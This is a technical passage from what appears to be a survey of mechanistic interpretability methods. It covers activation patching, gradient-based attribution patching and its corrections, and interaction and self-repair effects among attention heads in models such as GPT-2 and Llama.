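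A patch that moves activations outside their natural range can invalidate an experiment by activating a pathway that the model never otherwise uses. If leaving that range doesn't affect what later layers compute, it is harmless for most claims.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which one hidden neuron outputs zero on every natural input. They take an input from class B and add the average difference between the classes, which should turn it into class A. That neuron now outputs 0.5, and this alone flips the decision to A. The experiment gives the expected answer through a neuron that plays no part in the network's normal decisions. A patch can also look harmless on the tested prompts but change the model's behaviour in other contexts.

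In a DAS experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, a penalty that pulls altered activations toward natural ones reduced the shift between them without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues caution that hidden pathways can still be active when the shift is smaller, and they had no general method for telling harmful shifts from harmless ones.

*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested methods for detecting patches that succeed through the wrong pathway. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. These pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, and switching them off showed which successful patches had depended on them. The distance between a patched activation and natural ones was a poor indicator of this dependence. On a task about gendered pronouns, two common distance measures did worse than guessing, because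 patches that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

Liu and Chen had more success with a test that examines what happens after the patch. It reruns the patched pass while keeping each later MLP neuron within its range on natural prompts with the same answer. If much of the decision disappears, the patch depended on unusual activity. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on such activity, and none of the successful whole-vector patches did.

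This is reassuring about ordinary patching, but the test can miss a lot. It detected 80% to 94% of the cases in which a planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their normal range, but at most 2.6% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. It also covers only MLP neurons at the last token position, not attention heads. Directions found by training need more caution than ordinary patches. When Liu and Chen barred DAS from the most obvious directions in one model, about 30% of its successes on a grammar task depended on unusual activity.

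### Whether papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability papers should state such assumptions whenever they make causal claims. They object to papers that report a large patching effect or a faithful circuit as causal evidence without explaining why the result identifies the mechanism.

To see how common this is, one coder first examined ten papers and searched their main texts. None had a section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some of these assumptions. Two coders then independently classified 30 papers, and neither recorded a dedicated section in any.

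The result for the 30 papers is weaker than it sounds. The coders saw only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and research area, so they could not have found a section in the main text. They also agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of papers. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.26. Kappa was 0.43 for whether a paper used a validation metric in place of stated assumptions, and the number that did was 19 or 26, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the disagreements.

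Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers are unclear about their assumptions, but an unclear coding scheme could have the same effect. They also write that Wang and colleagues patched 10 heads, although the IOI circuit has 26. The search of ten main texts is better evidence, but the sample is small and they chose it by hand.

Lin and Liu propose that authors say in the abstract whether a claim is causal, list the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. They respond to the objections that interpretability is engineering and not causal science, that formal disclosure is premature, and that it would become boilerplate.

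They do not discuss the objection that full access makes disclosure less urgent. They borrow the idea of disclosure from econometrics, where researchers have to defend their assumptions because they cannot rerun the economy, but someone who doubts a patching result can rerun the model with a different contrast prompt or output score. Mueller similarly favours counterfactual methods because researchers have complete control over a network and can easily obtain the counterfactuals they need.

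The objection is convincing for the effect itself, since anyone can recalculate the TIE of 8 in the product network and nobody needs to defend it. The objection is less convincing for the claim that a head detects repeated names, because repeating the experiment on the same prompts would also repeat any mistake in the choice of contrast, score or unit. Other researchers can look for such mistakes only if the paper describes those choices and the model is available to them. When a company patches an unreleased model, outsiders have to rely on what the company discloses.

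## Gradients as estimates of patching effects

Exact patching needs a forward pass for every unit, which becomes impractical when the units are small and the model is large. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model. Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching all of them from a single set of gradients. Nanda introduced the method in *Attribution Patching* as a fast way to find candidates for more rigorous tests.

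### A straight-line estimate

Let F(a) be the output score when a unit has the value a, with the input fixed and every later layer recomputed. The unit's clean value is a₁ and its contrast value is a₀. Noising moves the unit from a₁ to a₀, and a Taylor expansion expresses the resulting score through the derivatives of F at the clean value:

F(a₀) = F(a₁) + F′(a₁)(a₀ − a₁) + ½F″(a₁)(a₀ − a₁)² + …

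Attribution patching drops every term after the one with F′, which replaces the curve F with its tangent. The estimated fall in the score is then F′(a₁)(a₁ − a₀), the gradient times the change in activation. For a unit with many coordinates, such as the output of an attention head, researchers multiply the two coordinate by coordinate and add the products.

One forward pass on each of the two inputs gives all the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. A backward pass takes about as much computation as two forward passes, so the whole calculation takes about as much as four. Nanda compares this with patching each of the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL separately at each position of a 100-token prompt, which would take 120,000 forward passes, or about 30,000 times as much computation.

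The method can also estimate the effect of denoising, using the gradient from the contrast run. In the product network, the slope of Y with respect to M is 1 + 3B, which is 4 in the clean run and 1 in the contrast run. M changes by 2, so the estimates are 8 and 2. These equal the TIE and the PIE exactly because Y is linear in M when B is fixed. The run from which researchers take the gradient therefore determines which effect they estimate. Nanda's post uses the contrast run and Kramár and colleagues use the clean run, so scores with the same name can estimate different effects.

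### Where the straight line fails

Suppose Y = max(0, M − 1), and M is 0 in the contrast run and 3 in the clean run. Y is then 0 in the contrast run and 2 in the clean run, so patching M in either direction changes Y by 2. The slope is 0 at M = 0, which gives an estimated effect of 0, and 1 at M = 3, which gives an estimated effect of 3.

| Network | Gradient at clean run | TIE | Gradient at contrast run | PIE |
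|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Y = max(0, M − 1) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Adding the second-order term does not help. The function consists of two straight pieces that meet at M = 1, so its second derivative is zero at both M = 0 and M = 3. Many language models use smooth activation functions, but one that bends quickly causes much the same problem, because its curvature is close to zero away from the bend.

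The example also shows a risk in using gradients to measure interaction. No other unit is involved, so TIE minus PIE is zero, yet the two gradient estimates differ by 3. In the product network, the gradient estimates differ by 6, which is the correct interaction. A difference between the two estimates can therefore come from interaction with other units, the curvature of the unit's own effect, or both.

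Nanda tested the method on the IOI task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for head outputs and most whole layers, but poor for the residual stream and the first MLP. Patching the whole stream is a large change, and normalisation responds nonlinearly to large changes. Nanda suspects that the first MLP acts as an extension of the token embeddings, which take discrete values with nothing meaningful in between.

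### Finding circuits without measuring effects well

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied the formula to edges, the connections that carry one component's output to a later component. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), scores every edge and keeps those with the highest scores. They tested how well it recovered circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand, compared with ACDC, an earlier method that removes edges one at a time using real patches. EAP did better on two of three tasks and on average.

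The scores themselves were much less accurate. In a small model that completes Python documentation, they explained only 27% of the variance in exact patching effects. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so Syed and colleagues conclude that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. With such a weak relationship, random error in the scores could also have lowered the slope.

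Recovering a circuit requires only that the important edges rank near the top, so a method can do this well even with poor estimates. Syed and colleagues acknowledge that the hand-made circuits are also imperfect. They recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which did better than EAP alone on the documentation task.

EAP fails completely with some output scores, such as KL divergence, a common choice that measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from the original. KL divergence is zero in the clean run and cannot go lower, so its gradient there is zero and EAP gives every edge a score of zero.

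### AtP\* and the units that gradients miss

Kramár and colleagues treat attribution patching as a filter before exact patching. Exact patching will expose a score that is too high, but a unit that scores too low is filtered out and never checked, so they concentrate on two causes of these false negatives.

The first is attention saturation. A head's attention weights come from a softmax, which is almost flat when one token has nearly all the weight. If a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by 6, the favoured token gets a weight of 0.998. If patching the query changes the difference to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02. AtP\*, the improved method, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two forward passes.

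Cancellation can also make a unit's estimated effect much too small. Suppose a neuron raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. The second repair, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer each time, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the layer that carries the −9 leaves an estimate of 10, which raises the average, so the neuron no longer looks unimportant.

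In Pythia-12B, GradDrop corrected three especially large misses among the neurons. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5 and 12 times as large as their total effects, which is what cancellation between direct and indirect effects would produce. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes. Averaging over many prompts made GradDrop less useful, because the cancellation usually depended on the prompt.

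Even with both repairs, the method can miss units. Kramár and colleagues therefore estimate how large a missed effect could be. They set aside the units with the highest scores and patch random subsets of the others. For each unit, they compare the average effect of the subsets that include it with that of the subsets that do not. They then use a statistical test to set an upper limit, for example at 99% confidence, on the effect of any missed unit.

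This limit assumes that the effects of different units are roughly additive. If each unit of the product network is in half of the subsets, the comparison gives M an effect of 5, although its TIE is 8. Strong interactions can therefore make the limit too low. Smaller subsets reduce the bias.

Kramár and colleagues tested models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that attribution patching located the most important units with less compute than any alternative they tried. They did not test how closely its scores matched the sizes of the effects.

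### Averaging slopes along a path

Integrated gradients is another way to deal with flat regions. In the example with max(0, M − 1), the slopes at M = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are 0, 1 and 1. Multiplying each slope by a step length of 1 and adding the results gives the correct effect of 2.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, combined this idea with EAP. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the contrast and clean inputs in m different proportions and averages the gradient over the blends:

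score = (a₁ − a₀) × (1/m) Σₖ F′ at blend k

Five blends were enough in the experiments, so the method takes about five times as much compute as EAP. It also works with KL divergence, because most of the gradients don't come from the clean run.

However, EAP-IG blends the inputs, which moves every unit at once, so it does not estimate the effect of patching one unit. In the product network, M's score approaches its conductance of 5 as the number of blends grows, which matches neither the PIE nor the TIE. To estimate the TIE, a researcher would have to move M alone and keep B at its clean value, which requires a separate calculation for every unit.

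This may explain why, on six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's scores always had a higher correlation with exact patching effects (above 0.8) than EAP's did, but not consistently smaller errors. EAP-IG was better than EAP at identifying the 50 or so most important edges but not at ranking all 32,491. Those few edges matter a great deal. In a subject-verb agreement task, for example, EAP underrated the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP, and its circuits did not reproduce the model's behaviour at all until they had 1,000 edges.

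### Relevance rules in place of the gradient

*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps the change in activation but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. The method freezes normalisation, applies the identity rule to activation functions, and applies the equal-split rule to the gated MLPs of many newer models, which multiply two signals together. It still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

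The table gives the correlation with exact patching effects on 100 IOI prompts, first for attribution patching and then for RelP.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

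RelP was better almost everywhere, and much better for MLP outputs in the GPT-2 models. RelP was much weaker in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, where the best correlation was 0.62.

Correlation also ignores scale: scores that are all double the true effects still correlate perfectly with them. Relevance rules can introduce scale errors. In the product network, the equal-split rule gives M a score of 5, whereas the gradient gives the exact effect, 8. RelP is therefore well supported for ranking units on this task, but less so for measuring their effects.

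### The Hessian-vector correction

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, return to the Taylor expansion and study what it leaves out. Write δ for the change in a unit's activation. When the activation is a vector, its curvature is a matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian H. The error of attribution patching is then

error = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where the first part is the second-order term and the remainder contains everything of higher order. Their correction adds ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate. The full matrix would be far too large to compute, but only its product with δ is needed. A program gets this Hessian-vector product by taking the gradient, multiplying it by δ, and differentiating the result again.

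For example, suppose Y = M² and M rises from 1 to 3. The true effect is 8. The slope at M = 1 is 2, so the gradient estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The second derivative is 2, so the correction adds ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which brings the estimate to exactly 8.

The reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. Here it is 4/4 = 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang suggest scoring all units with attribution patching and correcting only those with a reliability score above about 0.1 to 0.3.

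The theory assumes that curvature changes at a limited rate between the old and new activations. If L is the limit on that rate, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change in activations. Splitting the patch into K smaller steps and correcting each one reduces this bound by a factor of K². To check the assumption, Zhang and Wang estimated L from the curvature at three points along each patch. The resulting bound held for 82% of cases in GPT-2 small and 95% in Gemma-2-2B, with most of GPT-2's failures in the first layer. Three points can miss a sharp change in curvature, so the estimate of L may be too low.

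The assumption fails when the function has a sharp corner. For max(0, M − 1) at M = 3, the estimate is wrong by 1, but the curvature is zero, so the reliability score is also zero and the estimate looks reliable.

### Local and network curvature

Zhang and Wang conclude that the error comes mainly from the network after the unit rather than the unit's own activation function. In three models, the curvature of the output score with respect to a neuron's input was 2 to 66 times that of the activation function alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting the scores with the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%. They argue that this is why earlier fixes such as AtP\* and GIM, which changes how gradients pass through the softmax, are incomplete.

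The comparison does not establish this for neurons. Let z be a neuron's input, f its activation function and G the rest of the network. By the chain rule, the full curvature is

G″(f(z)) f′(z)² + G′(f(z)) f″(z)

The neuron's own contribution is f″ multiplied by G′, the slope of the rest of the network. Zhang and Wang used f″ alone, which can differ greatly from this product in size and can even have the wrong sign.

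Their results suggest that the activation function greatly affects the accuracy of attribution patching. Patching a neuron before or after its activation function has the same true effect, but in Pythia-410M, attribution patching had a median error of 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it.

| Unit | Model | Median error, gradient | Median error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | GPT-2 small | 5.1% | 1.3% |
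| | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.4% | 0.5% |
| | Gemma-2-2B | 7.4% | 0.8% |
| Neurons before activation function | GPT-2 small | 32.8% | 12.1% |
| | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% |
| Neurons after activation function | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% |
| | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Residual stream | GPT-2 small | 42.1% | 14.2% |
| | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% |

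For neurons, then, scoring the value after the activation function is more accurate and takes less compute than scoring the value before it and adding the correction. Kramár and colleagues had already chosen the post-activation value for this reason. The correction is more useful for heads and the residual stream, which have no such easy alternative.

### Accuracy on the most important heads

Medians include many heads that hardly matter, so Zhang and Wang also measured the average error for the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. They compared the correction, applied in one step and in five steps, with integrated gradients, which moved one head at a time in ten steps.

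| Model and task | Gradient | One step | Five steps | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | not run |

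The correction worked well on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B. In Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error because the change in activation was too large for a second-order estimate. On factual recall, every method left large errors.

These remaining errors are hard to explain by curvature alone. If each head is moved separately and the score's slope is averaged along the path, the estimate should approach the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. In Pythia-410M, though, the error was 17.3% with 10 steps and 18.5% with 35. Either the score changes very abruptly along the path or part of the error has another source.

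In GPT-2 small, for example, head 11 in layer 4 detects repeated names. Exact patching ranks it 7th of 144 heads on the IOI task, but attribution patching estimates its effect at less than a quarter of the true value and ranks it 27th. The correction recovers about half of the effect and moves the head up to 12th. Its reliability score of 1.32 would have been a reason to check the estimate.

Flags are less dependable in general. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all units, and only 36% of those flags were correct. The score was far more accurate once Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of units with the smallest effects or the smallest changes in activation.

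### What the correction costs

On Pythia-410M, attribution patching took 0.8 seconds per prompt for all units, and the correction took 2.2 seconds. On Pythia-2.8B, they took 3.1 and 8.9 seconds. Zhang and Wang explain that the correction is this fast because one calculation covers every unit. It multiplies the Hessian by the changes in all the units together and then reads off each unit's part.

However, each part includes cross terms between that unit's change and the changes in other units, which are not part of the effect of patching that unit alone. In the product network, Y is linear in M, so the gradient's estimate of 8 is exact for M. A joint calculation includes a cross term from the product of M and B, which lowers the estimate by 3, to 5.

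Handling each unit separately avoids the cross terms, but it takes at least one backward pass per unit, while an exact patch takes only a forward pass. For the same reason, exact patching, rather than integrated gradients, is the relevant baseline for the one-step correction. On Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, integrated gradients with ten steps per head requires 10,240 backward passes per prompt, or about 25 days on one GPU for each task. The one-step correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 hours in the larger models, but patching every head of Llama-3.1-8B exactly would take only 1,024 forward passes per prompt.

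### When to measure instead

A few exact patches can also show how far to trust the remaining estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) uses them to correct the estimates for unpatched neurons. On a single prompt, the errors for many neurons have the same sign, so the method patches a small sample of neurons from across the range of scores, finds the median error, and adds it to every unmeasured estimate. It uses the rest of its patching budget to measure the neurons with the highest scores exactly.

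With 256 patches per layer, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% in Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, compared with a baseline that spent the same time only on the highest-scoring neurons. In Qwen3-32B, the reduction was 14% to 18%. On 30 groups of prompts for Gemma-2-9B, the method also had lower errors than the Hessian-vector correction and integrated gradients at the settings tested.

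The sample has to be representative. When Zhang and colleagues instead took the median error from the highest-scoring neurons, the error on IOI was almost twice as large as with no shift. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were also unreliable. They cut the error in heads' average effects by 75% to 79% on factual recall, but raised it by 52% on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B.

Both ways of allocating the budget found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects. A researcher who only wants a shortlist therefore has little need for a correction and can patch the top candidates directly.

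Gradient scores can reasonably replace patches when a conclusion concerns thousands of units at once, such as which layers contain most of the important neurons. Even then, researchers should patch a random sample of units on the same task to check the scores. In Gemma-2-9B, bringing the total error down to 1% took 32 exact patches per layer for subject-verb agreement and 5,664 for factual recall, so accuracy on one task is a poor guide to accuracy on another. Gradient scores are best suited to head outputs and neurons after their activation functions. They are poorly suited to whole layers and the residual stream, but there are usually few enough of these to patch exactly.

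For a claim about a particular unit, a gradient score is only a reason to run the patch, which takes one forward pass per prompt. A claim that no other unit matters is harder to support, because patching only the highest-scoring units cannot reveal a unit with a large effect but a low score. On the IOI task, patching only the top 20 heads instead of all 144 would have missed head 11 in layer 4. When there are too many units to patch them all, the random-subset test can at least give a likely upper bound on the size of a missed effect.

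## Interaction between units

Noising and denoising are both exact, but in the product network noising gives an effect of 8 for M and denoising gives 2. In the redundant network, they give 0 and 1, respectively. The difference between the two effects is the interaction term, INT.

### Four forward passes

Noising and denoising M take four forward passes between them. With 1 for the clean input and 0 for the contrast input, their effects are

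TIE = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0))

PIE = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))

and subtracting PIE from TIE gives

INT = Y(1, M(1)) − Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(1)) + Y(0, M(0))

so that TIE = PIE + INT. In the product network, INT is 9 − 1 − 2 + 0 = 6. In the redundant network, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. Both effects describe the same change in M, but B has its clean value in one and its contrast value in the other. A positive INT means that the clean state of the rest of the model amplifies M, and a negative INT means that it makes M partly unnecessary.

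The table gives the scores of M and B under every method so far. The joint effect in its last column is INT.

| Method | Product: M, B | Redundant: M, B | Joint effect goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising (PIE); attribution patching from the contrast run | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | neither unit |
| Noising (TIE); gradient times activation; attribution patching from the clean run | 8, 7 | 0, 0 | both units in full |
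| LRP with equal splitting; RelP; conductance; EAP-IG with many blends; random-subset test | 5, 4 | 0.5, 0.5 | both units, half each |
| LRP with B frozen in the joint term | 8, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | M alone (product); half each (redundant) |
| Hessian-vector correction for all units at once | 5, 4 | 0, 0 | half each (product); both in full (redundant) |

The methods assign the same individual effect to each unit (2 for M and 1 for B in the product network, 1 for each in the redundant one) and differ only in how they assign the joint effect. Noising counts it twice and denoising leaves it out, so neither set of scores adds up to the total change. Equal splitting gives scores that add up to the total, but it assigns 5 to M in the product network, and no patch of M alone changes the output by that amount. The joint effect is the only source of difference here because M and B increase in proportion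 to each other and neither has a nonlinear effect of its own. In a real network, curvature and the choice of path also make the methods' scores differ.

### Bypasses and curvature

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that the bypass around every head makes such interactions hard to avoid. An early activation that reaches the output both through the head and around it is a recanting witness, like BMI in the alcohol study. PIE is the effect along the paths through the head when the bypass stays at its contrast value. Rankings of heads by TIE also include INT, but researchers usually interpret the result as the effect through the head alone.

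The size of INT depends on three things: how far the change of input moves the head, how far it moves the bypass, and how curved the later computation is. Write δ_M and δ_B for the changes in the head's output and the bypass. Both TIE and PIE add up the slope of the score as the head moves from its contrast value to its clean value. Their difference is therefore the amount by which that slope changes as the bypass moves, which is a second derivative. In symbols,

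INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. It follows that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × (largest curvature in the region)

In the product network, M changes by 2, B changes by 1, and the mixed second derivative is 3 everywhere, so the formula gives 2 × 3 × 1 = 6. The formula does not apply to the redundant network, because the cap has a sharp corner. The operations in most current transformers are smooth, so the formula applies to them. INT is zero if the head or the bypass is the same on both inputs, or if their effects add.

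### How much the two rankings differ

If INT were small, TIE and PIE would rank heads in nearly the same order. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones. In the greater-than task, the model completes a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" so that the second year is later than the first.

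| Task and contrast prompt | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement, one word changed between singular and plural | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, three unrelated names | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
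| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI results for GPT-2 small are the most informative comparison because they differ only in the contrast prompt. Swapping the names changes the activations less, which keeps INT small, consistent with the bound. This may also explain why Vig and colleagues found nearly equal effects in both directions when they changed "she" to "he", and assumed no interaction.

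A close contrast prompt isn't always better, though. Swapping the names also hides the heads that detect repetition. With three unrelated names, the effects of these heads come almost entirely through INT.

Interactions are also rare in the artificial transformers that researchers often use to test circuit-finding methods. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. It stores each program variable in separate directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. Patching one variable can produce an interaction only if a later operation combines that variable with something else that the contrast input also changes, for example by comparing two counts. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every unit and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly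 half of the cases where patching changed the output. Success on these models is therefore weak evidence that a method works on trained language models, where interactions are common.

### Interactions in the IOI circuit

The IOI circuit is useful for studying INT because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what its heads do, partly by ablating whole groups of them. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts, with three unrelated names as the contrast. L9H9 means head 9 in layer 9, and the ranks are out of 144 heads.

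| Head | Role | PIE | INT | TIE | Rank by PIE | Rank by TIE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| L9H6 | name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| L8H6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| L5H5 | induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| L3H0 | duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| L10H7 | negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

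Copying L9H9's clean output into the contrast run raises the score by 2.575, more than for any other head. Removing that output from the clean run lowers the score by only 0.294, because the rest of the model compensates for most of the loss. L9H6 ranks second by PIE but third from last by TIE, because removing its output from the clean run raises the score.

The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Restoring one of them in the contrast run has almost no effect, because that prompt has no repeated name and the other heads in the chain still have their contrast values. Removing one from the clean run breaks the chain. The top 26 heads by TIE include all nine of these heads, while the top 26 by PIE include only L5H5.

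These are averages over many prompts, and the values for single prompts vary widely. For 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of PIE across prompts is larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Sets of heads

INT shows that a head interacts with something but not with what. To find out, researchers can ablate two heads together and subtract the separate effects:

xINT(A, B) = effect of ablating A and B − TIE(A) − TIE(B)

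This cross-interaction is also the amount by which A's effect changes when B is removed. For M and B it is 9 − 8 − 7 = −6 in the product network and 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in the redundant one. The signs are the reverse of INT's because xINT is M's effect after B's removal minus its effect before. Larger sets also have terms for every triple, quadruple and so on, so a researcher cannot predict the effect of ablating a whole group from measurements of single heads.

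In the clearest example, ablating all 144 heads of GPT-2 small lowers the IOI score by 3.68, while ablating only the 26 heads of the circuit lowers it by 4.75. Ablating all the heads did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the score by 1.44 when the circuit is intact but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, so these heads help in the first case and push the model toward the wrong name in the second. The cross-interaction between the two groups is −2.52. A standard faithfulness test, which keeps the circuit and ablates everything else, would measure only the loss of 1.44.

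The detection heads and the negative name movers both have positive INT, but their cross-interactions with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. All 36 pairs of detection and S-inhibition heads have negative cross-interactions. The S-inhibition heads depend on the detection heads for information about the repeated name, so removing one makes the other less useful. All eight pairs of S-inhibition heads and negative name movers have positive cross-interactions. For instance, removing L8H6 reduces the harm that L10H7 does from 1.25 to 0.62. Heimersheim and Nanda compare chains of dependent heads to AND gates and parallel backups to OR gates, an analogy that fits the detection heads but not the negative name movers.

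The same happens with MLPs. On the greater-than task, ablating the second MLP of GPT-2 small lowers the score by 0.374 and ablating the third lowers it by 0.517, but ablating both lowers it by 1.107, more than the sum of the separate effects. Their functions evidently overlap, so testing them one at a time understates how much they matter.

Testing every combination soon takes a lot of compute. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and each needs its own forward pass for every prompt. The 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs. Automated methods therefore usually search greedily, testing one unit at a time and discarding those that seem not to matter. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows how this can fail on an AND gate with inputs A₁ and A₂. In a denoising search, restoring A₁ changes nothing, so the search discards it and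 leaves it at its clean value. Restoring A₂ then completes the gate, so the search keeps only A₂. If it had started with A₂, it would have kept only A₁. A noising search has the same problem with the redundant network, where it keeps whichever of M and B it tests last.

### Self-repair

Removing a unit may do little damage because later units compensate for the loss, an effect called self-repair. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in *The Hydra Effect*, using a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model completing factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time and measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the logit of the expected answer. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the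 lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suggested that backup heads might come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but dropout cannot be the whole explanation because this model was trained without it.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the drop in a head's direct contribution minus the drop in the final logit. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes. It was incomplete on average but varied widely from token to token, and sometimes exceeded the original loss. They identified two mechanisms and doubted that self-repair had a single explanation.

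Some self-repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head usually reduces the norm of the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up what remains. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that this accounts for 30% of self-repair. Self-repair can also come from neurons that oppose the head. Suppose head P adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron N responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing P also removes N's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The 0.7 difference counts as self-repair, although no other component has taken over P's function.

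Self-repair of this kind can occur whether or not INT is zero. If N always subtracts 0.7 times P, noising and denoising P both change the score by 0.3, so INT is zero. If a backup instead activates only when P is missing, noising P changes nothing while denoising it restores the full score, so INT is negative. Direct contributions differ from total effects in both cases, but noising and denoising give different results only in the second.

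Rushing and Nanda consider self-repair less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring effects. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they still stand out when self-repair offsets part of the effect of ablating them. Circuit finding is less reliable for heads near the cutoff and for tasks where self-repair is nearly complete.

### Finding backups by removing the primary heads

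In GPT-2 small, removing the three name movers lowers the IOI score only from 2.57 to 2.29. If the researcher also removes the eight backup heads, the damage is 1.9 times the sum of the separate effects. To find such backups systematically, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measure each candidate head twice, once with the primary heads in place and once without them:

score of u = size of u's effect without the primary heads − size of u's effect with them

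The size of an effect is the squared change in the model's logits, with each token weighted by its clean probability, so it can be computed without knowing the right answer. A head whose effect is the same size in both conditions scores zero.

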